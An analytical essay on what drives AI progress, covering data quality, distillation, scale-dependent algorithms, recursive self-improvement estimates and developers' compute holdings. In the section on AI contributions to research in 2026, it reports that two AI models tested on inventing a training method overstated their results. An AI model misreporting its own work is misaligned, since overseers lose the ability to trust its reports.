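Tenfold progress a year would add up to about a millionfold over the almost six years between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek V3. Ho finds it hard to see how changes in architecture and training algorithms could account for that, given how similar the two models are. A few methods whose gains grow with scale may explain part of it, but Ho thinks most of the progress comes from better data.

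The argument comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages. Now they use heavily processed data that targets the tasks they want a model to do well, and other models write much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. That figure leaves out the training of the original model, so it understates the compute a developer starting from nothing would need. Ho is not fully convinced that data explains all the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

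*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies the same explanation to nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimising the code and 8 from better data. On a logarithmic scale, data then makes up 45% of the gain that doesn't come from hardware. The breakdown is an informed guess, but a large effect from data is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text.

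If better data is the main source of software progress, a follower can't get all of that progress by reading papers. It has to buy some of the data and generate some with a strong model.

### Better models without larger training runs

Ho also points out that capabilities recently rose for about a year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

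The reason was that developers changed how they trained their models. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques could replace about nine tenths of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

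The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they often didn't produce the best models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing quickly again once developers had learned to use the new techniques at scale. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, they used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 had three years earlier.

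Ho thinks improved data explains this period better than scale-dependent methods do, because those methods need larger training runs to show their full benefit. Compute still mattered, though. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More recently, Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that compute went into finding the new techniques and generating data for them. Large models may also have helped to train smaller ones; Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. A regression on the compute of final training runs leaves out all of these uses, so it could understate compute's contribution even while it overstates the compute used for GPT-4.5.

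### Why the answer changes below the frontier

Because effective compute is a product, the contributions of physical compute and software add up on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows by a factor g_C each year and software efficiency by g_A, then

compute's share of progress = ln(g_C) / (ln(g_C) + ln(g_A))

The table compares fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the rate for the largest training runs, with 1.55-fold growth. The slower rate triples compute in two and a half years, so it is an upper limit for most of the leading models after GPT-4.

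| Software progress per year | Share due to compute if it grows 5× a year | Share due to compute if it grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 39% |
| 3× | 59% | 29% |
| 10× | 41% | 16% |
| 50× | 29% | 10% |

Estimates of compute's share of progress vary widely, but with Ho's best guess for software, the share is less than half in either case. These estimates may be too low for the frontier, because many of the faster estimates of software progress measure how quickly developers reproduce an existing capability. Distillation and knowing what works may help less with inventing a new one.

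Any fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score below the frontier has to come from greater efficiency. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute used for these models fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the fall was about 8,000-fold.

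These figures also don't count the training of the larger models used to make the small ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on the original's outputs, and 10^21.4 FLOP is roughly the compute for the retraining alone. A developer without a larger model to start from would have needed far more.

The cost of running models has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

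*The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall in price at 5-fold to 10-fold, while earlier work by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the capability. Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found an initial rate of 75-fold a year, which dropped to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that the first company to offer a capability can briefly charge a premium before competitors push prices down. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Cheaper chips and smaller, distilled models also contribute, so the 13-fold figure does not directly measure software progress in training.

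The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This cost can keep rising even as a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, because better methods let more developers reach that level and also let those with large budgets go beyond it.

For competition, compute's share of progress over time matters less than its share of the gap between developers. Even if software accounted for nine tenths of all progress, two companies with the same methods would differ only in their compute. The "secret sauce" study estimates how efficiently each developer uses compute, but its estimates are least reliable for the leaders. It puts OpenAI at about ten times the efficiency of small developers, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate,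 so the data can't rule out that OpenAI has no advantage. The estimate also depends on how much compute the study assumes OpenAI used. If OpenAI's models took a tenth of that amount, OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as estimated, and much more of its lead came from better methods.

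## Do better methods themselves depend on large amounts of compute?

Many better methods do depend on large amounts of compute. A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose efficiency gain grows with training compute, so a developer with more compute gains more from the same published idea. The biggest known efficiency gain in language modelling came from a design change that helped small models a little and large models enormously. The equation E = A × C leaves out this dependence on scale because it gives A the same value at every scale.

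### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind it. Most of their experiments involved the Transformer, a 2017 design that processes all the tokens in a passage at once and is used in almost all current language models. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes tokens one after another.

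The researchers first removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

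They then trained both designs at many sizes on the same web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The largest model had 29 million parameters (DeepSeek V3 has over 20,000 times as many). For each design they fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9:

L = 1.9 + a / C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

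In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, as Ho reports for Epoch AI. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gave a total gain of over 20,000-fold from all the methods studied. A revised version has slightly different measurements and stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for compute budgets in 2023. The total there is 3,360-fold:

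| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Growing parameters and data equally | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The second row is the Chinchilla correction to the first scaling laws. It is also scale-dependent, because the old and new recipes gave similar results at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues used to derive the old one, but diverged in larger models. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, compared with 91% in the first version.

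Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from the growing benefit of two of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that, on the first version's figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

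The switch to the Transformer also increased the effect of a compute advantage. When one developer has a tenth of another's compute, its loss above the floor is 17% higher if both train LSTMs and 24% higher if both train Transformers. The developer with less compute still needs ten times as many chips to catch up, but its model is further behind until then.

This result describes the past more than the present, since everyone now uses Transformers. The rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

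However, the gain may not be a constant factor. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If that trend is right, a method that developers with little compute have adopted enthusiastically helps those with a lot of compute even more.

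### How far the trend can be extended

The main objection is that the experiments used very little compute. Ho notes that they covered 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so a claim about 10²³ FLOP extrapolates the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. The scale-dependence could itself change with scale. The revised endpoint has nearly the same problem, since it is still about five orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM runs.

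Small errors in the exponents become large when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that finding is much more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate. The LSTM's exponent is also uncertain because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might reduce the difference between the exponents.

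Some evidence comes from the middle of the range. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain using results from the original Transformer paper, which compared translation systems trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' trend gives about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Translation is a different task and some of the rival systems weren't LSTMs, but the comparison suggests that the trend is in the right direction and may somewhat overestimate the gain.

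The experiments also leave out improved training data, which Ho considers the main source of software progress, and post-training. The gains from better data may depend on compute differently. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. Reinforcement learning probably helps more at larger scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured how its efficiency gain changes with compute.

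### Sorting innovations by the compute they need

Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent innovations give a large benefit at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute. They reviewed the methods used in several families of language models and then tested some of those methods on small versions of GPT-2.

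Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a stable range, is their example of a compute-independent innovation. It sped up training in the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention is an example of a compute-dependent one. Attention relates each token in a Transformer to the others, and this variant does so with less memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had enough memory already, so it seemed to offer little. It became valuable once models were large enough for memory to limit them.

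Layer normalization and two other compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain even in the small models. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and did about as well as the baseline in the larger ones, with about 165 million parameters. These methods therefore improved with model size, as expected, but the experiments did not show the expected gain over the baseline. The claim that they help at scale rests on published results from other models.

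*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's account of the study, suggests that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain. Almost all of that comes from the Transformer and its derivatives. The Transformer also dominates the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, so the two studies are only weak evidence that innovations generally depend on compute. They are better evidence that one exceptionally important innovation favoured large developers.

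The classification also depends on the scale at which a method is most useful, which may differ from the scale at which it can be discovered. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A small developer could have made the discovery, and larger developers could still have gained most of the benefit.

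### Why research uses so much compute

Experiments use most of the research and development compute at followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as at the leading developers. Ho takes this as evidence that copying the leaders' methods saves followers only part of the work.

Developers have to test a method near the scale at which they will use it. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also lead developers to discard a method that would work in a larger model. Training a model of GPT-2's size to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea greatly improved models of GPT-4's size.

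A large experiment can also make a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a badly built Transformer. At current scales, it might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM when a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient, but the improvement would still be obvious. In a small test, the same flaws might hide the improvement completely. Compute can thus partly make up for a lack of research judgement, which adds to the leaders' advantage.

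The best evidence that better methods don't depend on large amounts of compute is Barnett's catalogue of 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments that introduced it and estimated the capacity of the hardware used. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training whole models. Some of those nine did need many chips for a short time.

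Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity required grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. That is beyond most universities but well within the reach of a compute-poor developer. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than a hundred such projects at once. Its disadvantage is that it could test fewer ideas than Anthropic, which could run more than a thousand such projects.

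Barnett counted only published successes. The catalogue omits the failed attempts that preceded them, many of the later experiments that checked whether a method worked at scale, and closed developers' unpublished methods, which may have needed far more compute. It therefore shows that small experiments can produce useful methods, but not how much compute it takes to find and verify one.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though developers can run fewer experiments near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. On this view, researchers can usually do without a frontier-sized test, but the tests they need still grow as the frontier does.

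### Does scarcity encourage invention?

A shortage of compute might make researchers better at using it. Barnett's catalogue comes from a period when the leading developers had plenty of it, and researchers with less would have reason to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations the catalogue lists for V3, although that count may be inflated because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

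Small developers also lose less money when an unusual design fails. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's work on attention and reinforcement learning as examples of what talented researchers can do under pressure to save compute.

A failed final run can still take a larger part of a follower's budget, though, even if it costs less money. On Denain and Wu's figures, final runs take more than twice as large a share of research and development compute at MiniMax as at OpenAI, so a failure would use up more of MiniMax's budget. At Z.ai, the share lost would be about the same as at OpenAI. The leader can also try a risky design in a medium-sized experiment that is as large as the follower's final run, without betting its next product on the result.

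Judging by the record, a shortage of compute has helped research somewhat, but less than its supporters claim. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute. This doesn't prove that compute produced the ideas, because the same companies also hired many of the best researchers. But if scarcity were a large advantage in research, developers with little compute should have originated more of the biggest changes. Their best-known inventions mostly make existing approaches more efficient.

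### AI researchers and the threshold of 1

So far, human researchers have come up with the ideas and compute has tested them. If AI does the research, compute supplies the labour as well. A better model then speeds up the research that leads to the next one, and whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. If S is all the research effort to date, software efficiency follows

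A = constant × S^r

Doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research speeds up in proportion to A because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. After each doubling of efficiency, the next one takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, but the work goes twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the following ones take:

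| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months |

If this value is above 1, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and progress slows.

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that software progress is threefold a year. If it is closer to Ho's best guess of tenfold, and research effort grew as fast as those estimates suppose, r would be about twice as high. Scale-dependence could instead mean that the estimates are too high. If much of the past gain came from applying the Transformer to ever larger training runs, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from compute. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before,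 but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

Forethought adds that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely, because each new level of compute may allow methods that would have been useless below it. The number of discoveries available at 10²⁷ FLOP, where AI researchers might begin their search, would then be a poor guide to the number available at 10³².

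*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) approaches the question through productivity. It gives a very rough calculation for Anthropic, using a capability index on which Claude Opus 4.8 is about one point above Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if the step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive. Even a fourfold productivity gain from AI, very likely an overestimate according to the paper, would imply only 9% per point. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

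### Would experiments hold AI researchers back?

Adding more AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. How serious this bottleneck is depends on how easily extra labour can replace experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop AI progress from accelerating. But this result is sensitive to what counts as research compute. If progress requires experiments at frontier scale, compute could remain a bottleneck even when AI does all the research labour.

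Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses an intermediate assumption, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains:

speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Quadrupling labour while keeping compute the same speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.1. AI progress as a whole speeds up less, because developers also improve models with larger training runs and more data. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the overall speedup at a factor of 1.75.

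Under the same formula, a leader could pull away without increasing its share of the world's chips. Suppose it has ten times the follower's compute and both employ the same number of equally good researchers. The leader's software then improves 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. Now suppose AI does all the research at both companies and each runs AI researchers in proportion to its compute. The leader then has ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiments, so its software improves ten times as fast.

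A leader that improves faster doesn't always keep widening the gap, because it also reaches the harder discoveries first. If r is 0.5 in the simple loop above, and the developers learn nothing from each other, the leader's efficiency levels off at about ten times the follower's. Together with its chips, that gives it about a hundred times the effective compute. If r is 1 or more, the ratio keeps growing. In reality, the follower would learn from the leader's models and publications, which would narrow the gap, but it would probably also have worse AI researchers, which would widen it.

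### What AI contributes to research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It measures how much of the existing work AI can direct, which may not be the work that produces new methods.

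Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness. In its two case studies, agents worked on researchers' unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering but lacked research judgement, and the researchers rejected both resulting papers.

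These results don't contradict METR's finding, based partly on benchmark scores, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. An assistant that builds experiments quickly can be very valuable even if it rarely produces a good idea.

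The same article reports that employees who used the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula implies that a twelvefold gain in labour would make software progress almost four times as fast, even with no extra compute. The scores may not show this speedup because the employees overestimate the benefit or because the newest model has not had time to affect them, but a bottleneck elsewhere in research would also explain the gap.

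METR saw no evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or a shortage of new methods would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident in this, having changed its mind several times as more data came in. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

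Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck simply by buying enough chips. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that counting the added compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, a follower that bought access to equally good AI researchers would get much less out of them unless it could also expand its experiments.

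In any case, followers don't have access to equally good AI models for doing research. The models behind the recent productivity gains at Anthropic were unreleased, so competitors could use only older ones. That puts competitors a few months of progress behind at the current pace, and further behind if the pace increases.

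## What else does a large stock of compute buy, and when does it fail to buy a lead?

Besides faster research, a large stock of compute lets a developer serve more customers, run longer reasoning and do more reinforcement learning. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can still make a flagship product, but a competitor with ten factories can make far more of it, at a lower cost per unit, and try out new products at the same time. Similarly, a developer with little compute can train a competitive model by concentrating its chips on one training run, but then be short of compute for everything else.

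Heim expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025 and thought this would matter less than total compute. Given the four-month lag of early 2026, the forecast was slightly too generous, but the argument about total compute doesn't depend on it. If AI systems do the work of employees, then

number of AI workers = inference compute / compute per worker

and ten times the compute supports ten times as many workers. A follower could field just as many if its model needed a tenth of the compute for the same work. But the compute-rich are looking for the same savings. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) puts the cost per task of its new Muse Ember at about a third of that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for the same score.

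### Who has the compute

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of five American developers' compute in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column shows how far each would trail OpenAI if all five had equally good methods, using the lag formula with effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
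| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Half a month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 3 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5 months |

These lags are short enough that somewhat better or worse methods could change the order.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. That is about 14% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Earlier that year, Heim put China's share at 12% and the United States' share at 77%. China as a whole has more compute than OpenAI, but many companies share it.

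The difference is greater at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $6.4 billion, and its *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 1.1 million at $35.8 billion. Huawei paid about two and a half times as much per unit of compute, and its site needs about two and a half times as much power per unit. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than 8% of what it expects Colossus 2 to have a year earlier.

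### What incumbents gain

OpenAI has around a billion users to serve. A developer that can't meet demand has to raise prices, limit use or turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In a shortage like this, customers may choose an available model over a slightly better one they can't get.

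A large stock of compute also lets a model reason for longer on each task. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) compares two Meta models at several levels of reasoning effort. Both improved with more effort, even on types of task Meta had not targeted in post-training. The newer model, Muse Wonder Full, did better on these unfamiliar tasks than expected from the older model's trend. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, so compute used in pre-training may make compute used later in post-training more useful.

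The newest chips are particularly good for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can run. A company that can afford to keep replacing its hardware therefore increases its capacity to run agents faster than its raw computing capacity.

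Large-scale reinforcement learning needs compute both for the model to attempt a great many tasks and for the developer to train it on the results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees with Nathan Lambert that training on a stronger model's outputs can't fully replace this trial and error, so a follower probably has to build its own practice environments and pay for the attempts. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Anthropic had more than a million at the end of 2025, so it could train several models with reinforcement learning while it pre-trained the next one. A developer with a tenth of the chips would have to choose which of these runs to do.

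Revenue then pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, according to Financial Times figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue at July's rate would more than cover that. At that rate of spending, Anthropic spends in about six days what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on compute in 2025.

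Incumbents can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Even after accounting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Ho suspects this is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

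The last advantage is an early place in the queue for chips and power. A site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment takes years to prepare, so companies sign contracts long before they need the capacity. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 Microsoft signed contracts worth over $300 billion for 10 gigawatts of capacity that will arrive in late 2027 and 2028. If a follower raises the money in 2027, others may have already taken most of the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years.

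### Plenty of compute without a lead

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, seems to show that these advantages are not enough to secure a lead. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that xAI's largest training cluster would have more data centre capacity than Meta's or Anthropic's by the third quarter. But in July 2026 Musk wrote that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to Financial Express' *‘I was wrong about Anthropic’, Elon Musk hails Claude Fable*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that when a user asked on 10 November how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk replied "Not as good" and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

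This is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because xAI had the largest building but not the most compute overall. At the end of 2025 it had about a third of OpenAI's compute and half of Anthropic's, and Anthropic now also uses part of Colossus 2. On the 2025 figures, compute alone would put xAI about three months behind Anthropic. If Musk's forecast is right, xAI will pass Opus 5.5 about four months after its release on 22 September, not much later than its compute would predict. xAI has already drawn level on some tests. For example, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agent tasks in August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

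There are better signs that xAI used its chips badly. SpaceX rented out its older site, Colossus 1, because it couldn't make it work for its own models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The site had an ageing network, slow connections and a mix of several generations of Nvidia chips. Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The Decoder described high staff turnover and weak demand from businesses in 2025. Musk says engineers have since rewritten the software that runs Grok's reinforcement learning and inference.

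Meta is a clearer example of a company with a large stock of compute but no lead. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a tenth of the world's total and more than OpenAI rented. But in its quarterly results (Meta, 2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, "our first frontier model". By that standard, Llama 4, Meta's main release of 2025, was not at the frontier. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the recommender systems that select posts and advertisements, which may partly explain why.

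Meta recovered quickly once it changed course. In the summer of 2025 it began rebuilding its AI work from scratch and offered top researchers enormous pay packages. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Fourteen months after the restart, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports these scores.

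Meta replaced its staff, software and hardware together, so nobody can say how much of its recovery came from chips. But few companies could have paid for such an overhaul. Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it expects to spend $135 to $145 billion for the year. Its large budget didn't prevent a generation of disappointing models, but its advertising business could fund a second attempt, which gave it time to correct its mistakes.

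### Did Anthropic get ahead with less?

Anthropic got ahead with less compute than its main rivals, but not much less. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the technology writer Tae Kim. The gap in hardware was smaller. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9.

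By the lag formula, the gap in the bills amounts to a lag of about four months, and the gap in chips to about two. A company could make up for that with better research or a better choice of market, and Anthropic concentrated on coding tools early. A tenfold gap would mean a lag of 11 months. Anthropic had roughly as much compute as Meta's AI laboratory and twice as much as xAI, so its rise is good evidence that efficiency and judgement can overcome a gap of about twofold, but weak evidence about a compute-poor developer's chances.

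Anthropic did not stay frugal. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, to $30 billion, and it needed more chips to serve the new customers. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing capacity. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from a direct competitor for about $1.25 billion a month. Kim argued that having underestimated demand would probably hurt Anthropic.

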